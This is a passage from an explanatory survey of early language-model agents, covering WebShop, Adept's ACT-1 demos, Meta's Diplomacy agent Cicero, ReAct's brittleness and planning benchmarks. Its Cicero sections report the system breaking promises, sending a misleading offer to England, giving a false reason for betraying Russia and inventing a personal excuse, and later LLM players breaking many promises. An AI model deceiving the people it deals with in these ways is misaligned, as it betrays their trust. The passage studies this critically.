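The trained agents did nearly as well on Amazon as in the simulation, but somewhat worse on eBay. On Amazon, they beat the simple rule by only six to eight successes in 100 attempts, which could be chance, but their average rewards were clearly higher, at 0.615 and 0.659 compared with 0.458. The instructions described products from Amazon, which may partly explain the drop on eBay. People also did worse on eBay.

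The transfer was real but limited, because WebShop's products came from Amazon and a translation program turned the live pages into the simple text format that the agents had trained on. The test required only skills the agents had already learned, which were searching, comparing and choosing options in a shop. Their main advantage over people was speed. They took less than 8 seconds per task on Amazon, while people took 815 seconds on average.

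### What Adept showed

Adept's announcement, *ACT-1* (2022), made a much broader promise. It described a foundation model trained on every software tool, programming interface and web application as a practical path to general intelligence. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that can serve as the basis for many uses.

ACT-1's Chrome extension gave the model a "custom 'rendering'" of the visible part of a page, which Adept designed to work across different websites. Adept didn't explain what the rendering contained. The model could click, type or scroll using the interface elements available on the page, so ACT-1 resembled WebShop's agents more than DeepMind's network, which chose positions on the screen.

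In the first video, a user asks for a house in Houston for a family of four, with a budget of $600,000. The model opens the property site Redfin and adjusts the search settings until a matching house appears, according to Spiria's *ACT-1, your new AI assistant* (2022). Another video shows it working in Salesforce. The Decoder's *Startup Adept shows off universal AI software control via text input* describes others, in which the model looks up answers on Wikipedia, and finds a refrigerator for under $1,000 on the classified-ads site Craigslist, then contacts the seller through Gmail. This last task required it to carry information from one program to another, which neither MiniWoB++ nor WebShop tested.

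In a spreadsheet video, the user asks for a new column, the model enters the wrong formula, and the user types a hint about the right one. The model then fixes the column. Adept wrote that one piece of feedback was enough for such corrections and that the model became more useful "with each interaction". The video can't show whether the model's weights changed or whether it would avoid the same mistake in a new spreadsheet. Adding the hint to the prompt would be enough to produce this correction, much as editing a thought could redirect ReAct.

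### What a demonstration can establish

Adept didn't report success rates, how many attempts each video had taken, or the model's size or training data. It disclosed that it had sped up the videos and acknowledged that the model needed to become faster.

If the videos are genuine, they establish that ACT-1 could carry out these sequences on real websites at least once. That was worth knowing in 2022, but it puts almost no lower limit on how often the model succeeded. If a system succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

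1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A system that works one time in ten has an 88% chance of producing at least one good video in 20 attempts. Adept may have needed only one attempt for each video, but a viewer can't tell. WebShop's agents also completed some purchases perfectly, and a video of only those purchases wouldn't show that the agents failed about seven times in ten. Viewers also can't tell how closely the tasks on screen matched the tasks in training, so Adept's videos provide little evidence of how well its system would work on unfamiliar websites.

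Adept promised a technical post with "much more detail", which might have answered these questions, but it doesn't seem to have appeared. In the list of posts on the page with Adept's *Announcing our Series B* (2023), the next entry after ACT-1 is about a faster way to train Transformers on long sequences, followed by news of $350 million in funding. The research posts Adept lists up to August 2024 cover newer models, hardware faults and a language for writing workflows, but none is a technical account of ACT-1.

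Much of the press coverage repeated the company's claims. The Decoder described the videos in detail and called the ability to learn from feedback one of ACT-1's most interesting features. VentureBeat reported on a talk by Adept's co-founder Kelsey Szot at a conference run by Oracle, whose cloud service Adept used to train its models. The article quoted Szot as saying that Adept was training a model to use "every piece of software on your computer", but it included no test results.

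*ACT-1*, in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, was more sceptical. It pointed out that Adept had disclosed almost no technical details and doubted that the model would be reliable. Its best objection was that people who use such a model for things they can't do themselves, a use Adept advertised, may not notice its mistakes. Someone who doesn't know how to write a spreadsheet formula, for example, may not recognise a wrong one. In the spreadsheet video, the correction worked because the user already knew what the column should contain. One reader commented that the demonstrations were "slick" but that there was no other evidence of what the model could do.

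For its successor model, ACT-2, Adept moved to the kind of interface that DeepMind had used. The model worked from the pixels on the screen and acted through coordinates and keystrokes. In November 2023, Adept claimed that enterprise customers, whose workflows it helped to set up, saw reliability above 95%, but it did not explain how it had measured this (Adept, 2023). Other users could expect to need "some careful prompting" and had to specify a task as a series of actions such as "click" and "type", whereas a single sentence had been enough in the videos of 2022.

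## In Meta's Cicero, what did the language model do and what did the planner do?

In Cicero, a planner chose moves in the board game Diplomacy, and a language model wrote messages about those moves to the other players. In the systems described earlier, by contrast, one model usually wrote the next action or scored the possible ones. Bakhtin and colleagues published the Cicero paper online on 22 November 2022, eight days before ChatGPT appeared.

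### Why Diplomacy is hard for a computer

Diplomacy takes place on a map of Europe just before the First World War. Each of the seven players controls a country's armies and fleets, and they compete for 34 regions called supply centres. A player who holds 18 of them wins outright. On most turns, the players first negotiate through private messages, then all submit their orders at the same time.

If two units of equal strength try to enter the same region, neither gets in. A player therefore needs a second unit to support an attack, which may belong to another player. Players can rarely advance far alone, so they make agreements, but the rules don't require anyone to keep them.

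A program can learn chess or Go by playing against itself. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, some methods of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. This guarantee doesn't hold when several players can cooperate, because the program may settle on habits that work only with copies of itself. Bakhtin and colleagues had already seen this in Diplomacy without messages, where a self-play method that was superhuman in two-player versions did poorly in games with several people. Language makes the problem worse, since earlier programs that learned to communicate through self-play had developed wording that people couldn't interpret.

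Imitating people has a different weakness, which the supplement to Bakhtin and colleagues' paper illustrates with a network trained to predict human moves. In one position, the network gave a 94% probability that England would ship an army to Norway. The researchers then added a message in which Russia thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had agreed to nothing. The probability of Belgium rose to 85%. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement, so the network had learned to treat the message as a sign of one. An opponent could have exploited this.

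### How the planner chose a move

Cicero's planner combined imitation of human players with a search for good moves. For the imitation, a network was trained on games from the website webDiplomacy. The full collection held 125,261 games, 40,408 of them with dialogue, and 12.9 million messages. The network used the board and Cicero's conversations to estimate how likely people would be to make each move. Bakhtin and colleagues call these probabilities the anchor policy.

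The planner then adjusted the probabilities with a method called piKL. It assumes that each player i wants a strategy π_i that makes this quantity as large as possible:

U_i(π_i, π_−i) = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ × D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here π_−i stands for the other players' strategies, u_i is the score that player i can expect, and τ_i is the anchor policy. The last term is a penalty for departing from human play. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

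D_KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ_a π(a) × log( π(a) / τ(a) )

The sum runs over all the moves a under consideration. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows quickly when π often picks moves that people would almost never make. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the search, each player's strategy takes the form

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp( Q(a) / λ )

where Q(a) is the average value of move a against the strategies the other players have used so far in the search. Suppose people choose an ordinary move 90% of the time and a better one 10% of the time, and that the moves are worth 0.20 and 0.26 of the game's total score. These invented figures give the following predictions:

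| λ | Ordinary move | Better move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.03 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.001 | almost 0% | almost 100% |

How closely a given opponent would follow human habits was unknown, so Cicero's planner drew λ at random from a range, originally 0.001 to 0.3, during the search. This also gave Cicero some protection against lies, though it had no lie detector. If a player would gain by breaking a promise, the low values of λ raised the predicted chance that the player would break it.

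The planner used a network trained by reinforcement learning to estimate how good a position was. It learned from self-play without messages, with a similar penalty that kept its play close to human play.

Because conversations are private, the planner made a separate prediction for each of the six other players, using only what that player and Cicero had written to each other. It combined the six predictions and chose Cicero's own move by maximising

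u(a, π_others) + 0.003 × log τ(a)

The second term slightly favoured moves that people would expect after reading Cicero's messages.

### From a planned move to a message

The intent linked the planner to the language model. It was a set of moves for Cicero and the person it was writing to. For the current turn, the intent contained the move Cicero planned to make and a move for the recipient. The planner chose the plausible recipient move that would help Cicero most. A separate imitation model filled in likely moves for the next turn.

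The dialogue model had 2.7 billion parameters, while PaLM had about 200 times as many. The researchers fine-tuned it to predict human players' messages given the board, the conversation so far and an intent. The game records didn't include intents, and a player's eventual move was an unreliable substitute because people lie and change their minds.

Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained another network to infer which moves a message pointed to. They trained it without the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest, judged partly by how likely the next turn was to open with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". So if a player falsely promised to enter Belgium, the label should still be Belgium, whatever the player did later. The dialogue model learned from these labels to write messages that matched the intent it was given.

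Two expert players on the team rated messages written for 126 situations. They judged 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a model that was given the board but no intent, and 76% for one that was given only the conversation. They rated 37% of Cicero's messages notably high in quality, compared with 21% for the conversation-only model.

Many messages were still unusable, so several filters checked them before sending:

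- Sixteen classifiers looked for nonsense, such as moves that had never happened. In the league games, they rejected 53% of the messages.
- Another filter rejected messages that made Cicero's planned move seem less likely.
- A third estimated how each of eight possible messages would change the recipient's moves. If the differences were large enough, it discarded the three worst for Cicero.

The last filter was meant to stop Cicero from revealing an attack to its victim. In outline, the whole process was:

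```
repeat until negotiation ends:
    anchor     = imitation_model(board, conversations)
    others     = predict_moves(anchor, value_network)
    my_move    = best_response(others, anchor)
    their_move = plausible move by recipient that helps Cicero most
    drafts     = dialogue_model(board, conversations,
                                my_move, their_move)
    send a draft that passes the filters, if one does
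submit the latest my_move
```

### One turn as France

In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero plays France and is stuck in a fight with England, although both would gain by stopping. Cicero proposes that England turn to Russia while France deals with Italy. Cicero's next plan depends on England's reply, because each new message changes the anchor policy and causes the planner to run again.

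If England agrees to leave the English Channel provided that France's fleet also withdraws, the planner estimates an 85% chance that England will retreat. Cicero, playing France, pulls back its fleet as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it can't trust France, the planner puts the chance of an English attack at about 90%. Cicero then keeps its armies where they are and sends the fleet against Edinburgh.

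England might also agree, but only if France moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. The imitation network alone might accept this condition, since people often do what they have just discussed. The planner rejects it because it would leave France too exposed. Cicero withdraws the fleet but leaves the armies in place to defend the coast.

In each case, the new plan becomes the intent for Cicero's next message. When time runs out, the system submits the last move it calculated.

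### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. The games stopped after the in-game year 1908. If no one had won outright by then, each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held.

Cicero's average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%. The shares in each game add up to 100%, so a higher score for Cicero lowers its opponents' average. An average player in a seven-player game would score 14.3%, and Cicero scored about 1.8 times that.

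Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It came first in an eight-game tournament within the league. In the supplement's full list of 83 competitors, Bakhtin and colleagues rank it tenth by average score, but six of the nine people above it had played only once. Only one player with a long record did better, with an average score of 35% over 11 games.

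The opponents did not know that one of the players was a program, although the website had a general notice about AI research. The researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and feared that people would treat a known bot differently. In earlier games without messages, some players had tried to identify the bot so they could attack it. No player's messages during the league games showed that they had recognised Cicero, though one player voiced a suspicion after a game. The researchers told all the players afterwards and asked for consent before publishing conversations.

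### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that the planner controlled the dialogue so that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". But after examining the published game records, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) called Cicero "an expert liar" in *AI Deception* and described several broken promises and false statements.

Some of the disagreement comes from the way Cicero planned. Suppose it intends to leave the English Channel and tells England so. Germany then offers to help attack London, and the planner runs again and gives the attack a higher value. Cicero switches to the new plan, so its promise to England, which was accurate when sent, is now false.

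The system did not record the promise as an obligation. The promise remained in the conversation and could affect the move only through the anchor policy, where its influence was weak. Even if the anchor policy made the attack 100 times less likely than keeping the promise, the planner would favor the attack if it raised Cicero's expected score by more than about 1.4 percentage points (0.003 × log 100). The planner also did not account for how a betrayal would affect Cicero's relationships later in the game.

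In one of Park and colleagues' cases, Cicero, playing France, agreed with England that both would keep their forces out of an area, then soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. A change of plan is enough to explain the broken agreement. But Cicero could keep quiet about the change, and the filter against revealing attacks made silence more likely, so England could go on relying on a promise that no longer matched the plan.

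Re-planning can also explain why Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite their non-aggression agreement, but not what Cicero wrote afterwards. When the person playing Russia asked about the betrayal, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it. The planner may have predicted this, but the dialogue model received only moves, not the reasons for them. The reply was therefore not a reliable account of why Cicero had attacked, though it was something a player might plausibly write.

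In the hardest case for Meta, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would help if anyone invaded the North Sea, and later told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that a change of plan can't explain it, because Cicero had planned the attack before it offered England protection.

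Their argument is strong but not conclusive. The planner ran so often that it could have dropped the attack while Cicero was writing to England and adopted it again later. The promise also concerned a possible future event, and intents for future turns came from imitation alone. A separate machine handled the conversation with each player and could be slightly behind on what Cicero had written to the others. In a test, the filter for messages that contradicted the plan caught only 65% of them. The intents logged with each message would help determine which of these happened.

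The message to England was still misleading under any of these explanations. Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than truth, which doesn't require an intention to deceive. But their claim that Cicero planned a fake alliance in advance goes beyond this definition. The planner searched over moves for the current turn, not over a series of messages, so nothing in the published design could have worked out such a scheme from the start.

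In the last case Park and colleagues describe, Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes, and a player asked where it had been. Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Re-planning can't explain this plainly false answer because no move was involved. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the dialogue model tended to invent details about its personal life, since players often discuss theirs in the training data. They blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce the problem. Park and colleagues suggest that the answer may have increased the player's trust. If it did, the cause was the model's imitation of human small talk and Meta's decision not to tell players that they faced a bot.

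Meta's claim therefore reasonably describes how Cicero chose what to write about its current move, but it is misleading if it suggests that other players could rely on Cicero's promises.

### How often Cicero broke its word

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how common broken promises were, which selected conversations can't show. They ran 24 new games, which took more than 200 hours of human playing time. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero took the remaining places. The players knew bots were present. They entered their planned moves before negotiating, and marked each message they sent or received as truthful or a lie.

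A program translated the messages into a structured form that made promised and suggested moves easy to extract. A commitment counted as broken if the promised move was missing from the sender's final orders. By this measure, Cicero broke commitments in 0.76% of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other and 1.2% of their messages to Cicero.

These figures favour Cicero, but only about half of the broken commitments that the program flagged were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones in the test sample. It also checked only for broken commitments to specific moves, so it would not have counted a false offer of a general alliance, which is close to what Park and colleagues believed they had found in the North Sea case.

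The players, however, marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. They were poor judges. Of the 162 messages from other people that they suspected, the senders had marked only five as lies. The 14.4% figure therefore reflects how far people trusted Cicero more than how often it deceived them.

People also lied more often to Cicero than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues give rates of 3.7% and 0.6%, but they divide both counts by all the messages people sent. Dividing each count by the messages people sent to that kind of recipient gives rates of about 5% and 2%.

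### Strategy or conversation?

Copies of Cicero won 20 of these 24 games, but they held 99 of the 168 places, so they would have won about 14 if every place had had an equal chance. Supply centre counts are better evidence of Cicero's strength. It averaged more centres than people did with each of the seven countries, although the gap ranged from 0.2 centres as Italy to 6.9 as Austria.

Cicero was less impressive as a negotiator. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient made a suggested move they had not originally planned. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9% of its own. People also became fairly good at recognising Cicero over the course of a game, now that they knew a bot might be present.

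To separate the effect of talking from that of planning, the researchers ran 180 games in which only copies of Cicero played. Three of the seven copies in each game could send messages, and the other four were silent. In some games the three wrote normally, in others they could send only messages about moves, and in the rest the system replaced their messages with random ones from old games. The most successful kind of communication added only about 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8.

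Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero won mainly through strategy. They are probably right, but games between copies of Cicero are weak evidence about games with people, because the value of sending messages can depend heavily on who receives them. In simulations by Bakhtin and colleagues, sending about four times as many messages raised Cicero's score from 32.0% to 50.4% against six programs that simply imitated people. These programs had learned that frequent, friendly messages usually come from friends. Against six copies of itself, the same change raised Cicero's score only from 14.3% to 15.7%.

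The league games give more direct evidence that conversation improved coordination. Cicero and another player successfully coordinated a supported move an average of 2.6 times per game. The average would have been 2.1 if Cicero had kept the orders it planned before any messages. Human players averaged 3.5.

Meta's work on Diplomacy without messages also suggests that the planning method is strong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Markus Zijlstra, an expert player on the Cicero team, saw unusual strategies in Diplodocus, a program whose approach Cicero's planner adapted. For example, Diplodocus sometimes played Germany mainly as a naval power, although people traditionally rely on its armies.

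### Diplomacy without a separate planner

By 2025, general language models could play the full game without Cicero's planner or any training specific to Diplomacy. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a wrapper that describes the board in text, including the nearest enemy units and all legal moves. It also gives the model its private diary and a record of its relations with the other countries. The same model writes the messages and the orders, so it makes the decisions that Cicero's planner made.

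The researchers had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The score combined years survived, supply centres held and a bonus for an early win. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average, 41.2, and Google's gemma-3-12b had the lowest, 29.4. The game engine rejected roughly 6% to 14% of orders as invalid, even though the prompt listed the legal ones.

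The models' play depended heavily on the prompt. Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, originally ordered its units to hold their positions 59% of the time. This fell to 24% after the researchers rewrote the instructions to demand attacks. With the rewritten instructions, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three.

Four of the models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises on average, as judged by a language model. These rates aren't comparable to Cicero's 0.76%, which measures broken commitments per message rather than per promise. The models' rates also include failures to act, so a model that promised support and then wrote an invalid order might count as having betrayed its ally.

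Negotiation did not clearly help the strongest model. Without messages, o3 beat Moonshot's Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, but with messages its lead was only 0.65, which could be chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relations may have made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. Their results show that a language model can play Diplomacy without a separate planner, but not that it can play as well as Cicero, because they did not test the models against people or Cicero.

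## Why did these systems fail on longer or unfamiliar tasks?

An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can still fail most long tasks, because one mistake may spoil the whole attempt. Some agents in 2022 also depended so heavily on the examples in their prompts that they failed when the type of task changed slightly.

### How errors multiply

Suppose that a task needs n steps, and that each step succeeds with probability p whatever happened before it. The chance of completing the task is then

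P(success) = pⁿ

| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

To complete a 20-step task nine times in ten, an agent would have to get 99.5% of its steps right.

A similar rule roughly fits the results of later agents. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) used data on 170 mostly technical tasks from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. He assumed a constant chance of failure for each minute that a person would need for the task, so doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of less than a minute.

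The formula treats every mistake as final, but agents can sometimes repair them. If an agent that gets 95% of its steps right notices every failed step and can retry it once, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the agent completes 20 steps 95% of the time instead of 36%. If it notices only half of its failures, it completes them 59% of the time. Ord's model fit the data well, which he took as a hint that AI agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer, perhaps because people correct more of their errors, although combining results from people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

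Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. If an agent gets 99% of steps right on half of its tasks and 90% on the other half, it completes 63% of 10-step tasks and 47% of 20-step tasks. If every step on every task had the same error rate, 63% at 10 steps would imply only 39% at 20. The agent therefore seems to become more reliable as a task goes on, though its error rate on each task never changes. Ord concluded in 2026 that failure rates probably do decline during a task, but Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve of success rates against task length can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve.

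An agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of METR's repeated runs of the same task. In 83% of the sets, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

Some errors of the 2022 systems were systematic, such as SayCan's stopping early on tasks with many steps and ReAct's repetitive loops. If SayCan tried again from the same position, it would give its possible actions much the same scores. *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) describes a similar failure in ALFWorld, a text-based household game. A model that had failed to get a desk lamp then looked for a CD only in places it had already searched.

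### What happened when researchers changed ReAct's examples

For each ALFWorld game, ReAct's prompt contained two solved games of the same type. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) changed only these examples to test whether ReAct succeeded because of its written thoughts or because the examples closely matched the new game.

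In some versions, the researchers moved all the thoughts to the start of each exemplar or replaced them with a placebo, such as advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. They also tried exemplars in which the player attempted impossible actions and nothing happened. Other versions made the exemplars less like the new game. One replaced 36 names of objects and places with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet". In others, one or both exemplars came from a different type of task.

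*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), a peer-reviewed version, added a prompt without any thoughts. The table gives its success rates. With each prompt, the two GPT-3.5 models played 134 games, and GPT-4 and Claude Opus, Anthropic's largest model in early 2024, played 60.

| Exemplars in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
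|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in ReAct | 27.6% | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
| No thoughts | 34.3% | 44.0% | 70.0% | 43.3% |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Impossible actions included | 43.3% | 47.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6% | 47.6% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| One exemplar of another type | 28.3% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 60.0% |
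| Both exemplars of another type | 1.6% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 6.6% |

When both examples came from another type of task, no model won more than 7% of its games, even though the types share many actions. GPT-3.5 Instruct won 52% of games when the examples matched the task, but only 9% when they showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to do the same with two.

Verma and colleagues concluded that ReAct's performance came from the similarity between the examples in its prompt and the task. They thought the models were retrieving approximate matches from those examples, and that neither the content of the thoughts nor their placement between actions explained the results.

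The evidence about exemplars is strong because performance fell sharply in every model. The evidence about thoughts is more mixed. Placebo thoughts lowered Claude Opus's score by 27 percentage points, so the content of thoughts seems to have mattered for that model. Small differences for GPT-4 and Claude Opus mean little, since a result near 50% in 60 games has a margin of error of about 13 points. Bhambri and colleagues print narrower margins, which correspond to 100 games for every model.

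The wrapper may have affected some scores too. A newer model, GPT-4o, won no games with any of the prompts because it put explanations before its commands, which the wrapper didn't accept. Bhambri and colleagues used the same wrapper for every model, which kept conditions equal but meant the scores partly measured how well each model followed the format. They also tested the prompts in WebShop, the simulated online shop, where no model succeeded more than 8% of the time, a rate too low for differences between prompts to be very informative.

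### Which of ReAct's claims survive

Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025), who criticised ReAct in *ReflAct*, used ALFWorld to compared acting without thoughts, writing a thought before each action as ReAct does, and writing a single plan at the start. Their own method, ReflAct, has the model write about its current situation and how this relates to the goal, instead of what to do next.

| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | One plan at the start | ReflAct |
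|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 85.1% | 85.8% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.3% | 53.0% | 59.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 53.7% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 21.6% | 29.1% | 30.6% | 60.5% |

ReAct beat acting without thoughts in all four models. Rozanov and Rei (2024), in *StateAct*, found the same with a version of GPT-3.5, using ReAct's exemplars with minor errors corrected. The model won 64% of games with thoughts and 41% without. The claim that written reasoning can improve a model's actions therefore still holds, though not for every kind of task. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) reports that leaving out the thoughts helped on simple tasks that mainly involved carrying out steps, while complex tasks still needed reasoning.

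The content of the thoughts also matters. ReflAct doubled the success rate of the smallest Llama model by changing what the model wrote before it acted. Kim and colleagues also inserted different thoughts at the same point in a game about heating an apple. A relevant thought made the right action more likely, and a mistaken one made wrong actions more likely. This explains how ReAct could lose some games that the same model won without thoughts.

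ReAct's claim about interleaving (alternating thoughts with actions) has less support. In Kim and colleagues' tests, making a single plan at the start worked about as well as interleaving, and in Bhambri and colleagues' tests it worked better than ReAct for three of the four models. But nothing in an ALFWorld house changes unless the player changes it, so these experiments don't test settings where conditions change during the task and may make the initial plan useless.

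Neither reply weakens the finding about examples, because neither compares thoughts under mismatched examples. ReAct showed that a model could learn a type of task from two examples, but not that it could apply the method to another type. Verma and colleagues didn't test factual questions, so their work doesn't affect ReAct's results with Wikipedia.

### Can language models plan at all?

*PlanBench* (2022), which Kambhampati also worked on with Karthik Valmeekam and others, tests planning more directly. Many of its problems involve stacking blocks. The model receives the rules, an example, a new arrangement of blocks, and a goal, then writes the entire plan at once. It may move only one block at a time and may not pick up a block with another on top.

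For instance, if a red block is on a blue one and the goal is to reverse them, a correct plan is to unstack the red block, put it down, pick up the blue block and stack it on the red one. A plan that begins by picking up the blue block is invalid because the red block is still on top of it. The model gets no observations along the way, so a failure can't be due to poor feedback or clumsy robot skills.

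Other problems require finding an optimal plan or making a new one after an unexpected change. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up by the same group, GPT-3, InstructGPT and the open model BLOOM all did poorly. None of the problems had more than five blocks, and most could be solved in eight steps or fewer. GPT-3 and BLOOM solved none of the five-block problems, and InstructGPT did somewhat better overall. The group's preliminary human baseline for finding an optimal plan was 70%.

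Newer models do far better on problems from PlanBench. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested models on four of its problem sets, including block problems with disguised names. Without help from other software, Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% on average, GPT-5 mini 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 75%. These problems come from the same suite as the ones GPT-3 failed in 2022, but they are not exactly the same.

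*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used a much harder test of 360 new problems from eight planning domains. Some had up to 477 blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

| System | Problems solved | Solved with meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
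| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

The last column gives results after the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, so that a model could not rely on knowing what a truck or a block is. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it still recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, and earlier exposure to those domains may have helped. In the other four, it solved only seven fewer problems in total than with the original names.

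This test is also relevant to Verma and colleagues' conclusion, because both worked examples in each prompt came from other domains. GPT-4 and Claude Opus had failed almost completely in ALFWorld when their examples came from another type of task. The planning prompts also included a full formal description of the rules, while an ALFWorld player has to explore, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, dependence on closely matched examples now looks like a limitation of earlier models rather than of language models in general.

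Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps. If each step succeeds independently at the same rate, a 50% chance of completing 200 steps requires 99.65% success per step. The newer models write long passages of reasoning first, so they can find and correct mistakes before giving a final answer. They also use far more computation than the conventional planners, which typically solve a problem within seconds on one processor core.

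### Four causes of failure

When an agent fails, the language model may be too weak, or it may not find out what its actions did. It may also lose track of information in a long record, or its commands and skills may not be able to do what the plan requires. The best evidence for each cause comes from experiments that changed little else:

| Cause | Kept the same | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
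| Weak model | ALFWorld and ReAct's method | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters (Kim and colleagues) | 29% or 81% of games won |
| Missing feedback | PaLM, the kitchen robot and its skills | Reports on whether each skill had worked (Inner Monologue) | Success rose from 31% to 49% |
| Short context | ALFWorld and the language model | The model restated the goal at every step (Rozanov and Rei) | The advantage over ReAct grew as games got longer |
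| Narrow skill set | PaLM and the explicitly worded instructions, with 93% of plans correct | Mock kitchen or real kitchen (SayCan) | 87% or 47% carried out |

"Short context" covers two different problems. A prompt may be too long for the model, as when six ALFWorld exemplars did not fit into GPT-3.5 Instruct's context. A larger context would fix that problem, but not the second, which is that a model can make poor use of text that does fit. In Rozanov and Rei's experiment, restating the goal helped the model complete games of 40 to 50 steps, even though the goal was already at the top of the prompt.

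These causes also interact. Adding ReAct's thoughts raised the larger Llama model's score by 28 points and the smaller one's by only 8, so a weak model benefits less from the same addition. Similarly, feedback about failed grasps helps a robot that can succeed on another attempt, but not one that can never open the drawer wide enough.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

The headline scores of WebGPT and ReAct came from the best of several answers or prompts, and the extra attempts cost money. Simhadri points out in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* that researchers usually compare such agents by accuracy alone. The paper instead compares versions of ReAct at equal token budgets.

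Small tests make it worse. In most of SayCan's categories, a single instruction moved the score by nearly seven points.

Almost every paper also defines "human performance" differently. The papers compared WebGPT with contractors, WebShop's agents with selected experts, and GPT-3's household plans with those of people who had to use a fixed list of actions.

These systems ran in environments that suited their methods. WebGPT used a text-only browser, for example, and SayCan's robot worked in a kitchen stocked with objects it had practised picking up. These were sensible choices for a first experiment, but they removed difficulties that an agent would meet elsewhere.

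Scores can differ widely between studies even when the game and method are the same. ReAct with GPT-3.5 Turbo won 28% of ALFWorld games in Bhambri and colleagues' tests and 64% in Rozanov and Rei's, which used the same number of games but a slightly earlier version of the model and corrected exemplars. With GPT-4o, it won 0% in one study and 85% in another.

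## Did these systems show that predictors are easily made into agents?

Despite their failures, the systems of 2021–2022 persuaded some people on AI safety forums that Gwern had been right to predict that tools would become agents. In the discussion under a post called *AGI isn't just a technology*, one commenter wrote that language models showed "a very surprising lack of agency", and that alignment theorists had never predicted such a gap between intelligence and agency. Someone who thought Gwern had been right replied that the models "show an enormous amount of agency".

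The commenter who gave this answer pointed out that language models write plans even when nobody asks for one. They thought this was to be expected because agents had written all the training text, so the training was a form of behaviour cloning. They added that robots could use the models without further training. They also recalled that someone had connected GPT-3 to a command line within weeks of its release in June 2020 and tried to make it act on its own. Since then, Google had connected LaMDA to the internet, Adept's founders had started a company to turn such tools into agents, and OpenAI had given its models hundreds of plugins. The commenter said all of this had happened "exactly as predicted", because agency makes the models more useful.

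This argument combines three claims that need different evidence:

- People will turn predictors into agents.
- Doing so takes little work.
- The resulting agents are competent.

### Why people made the conversion

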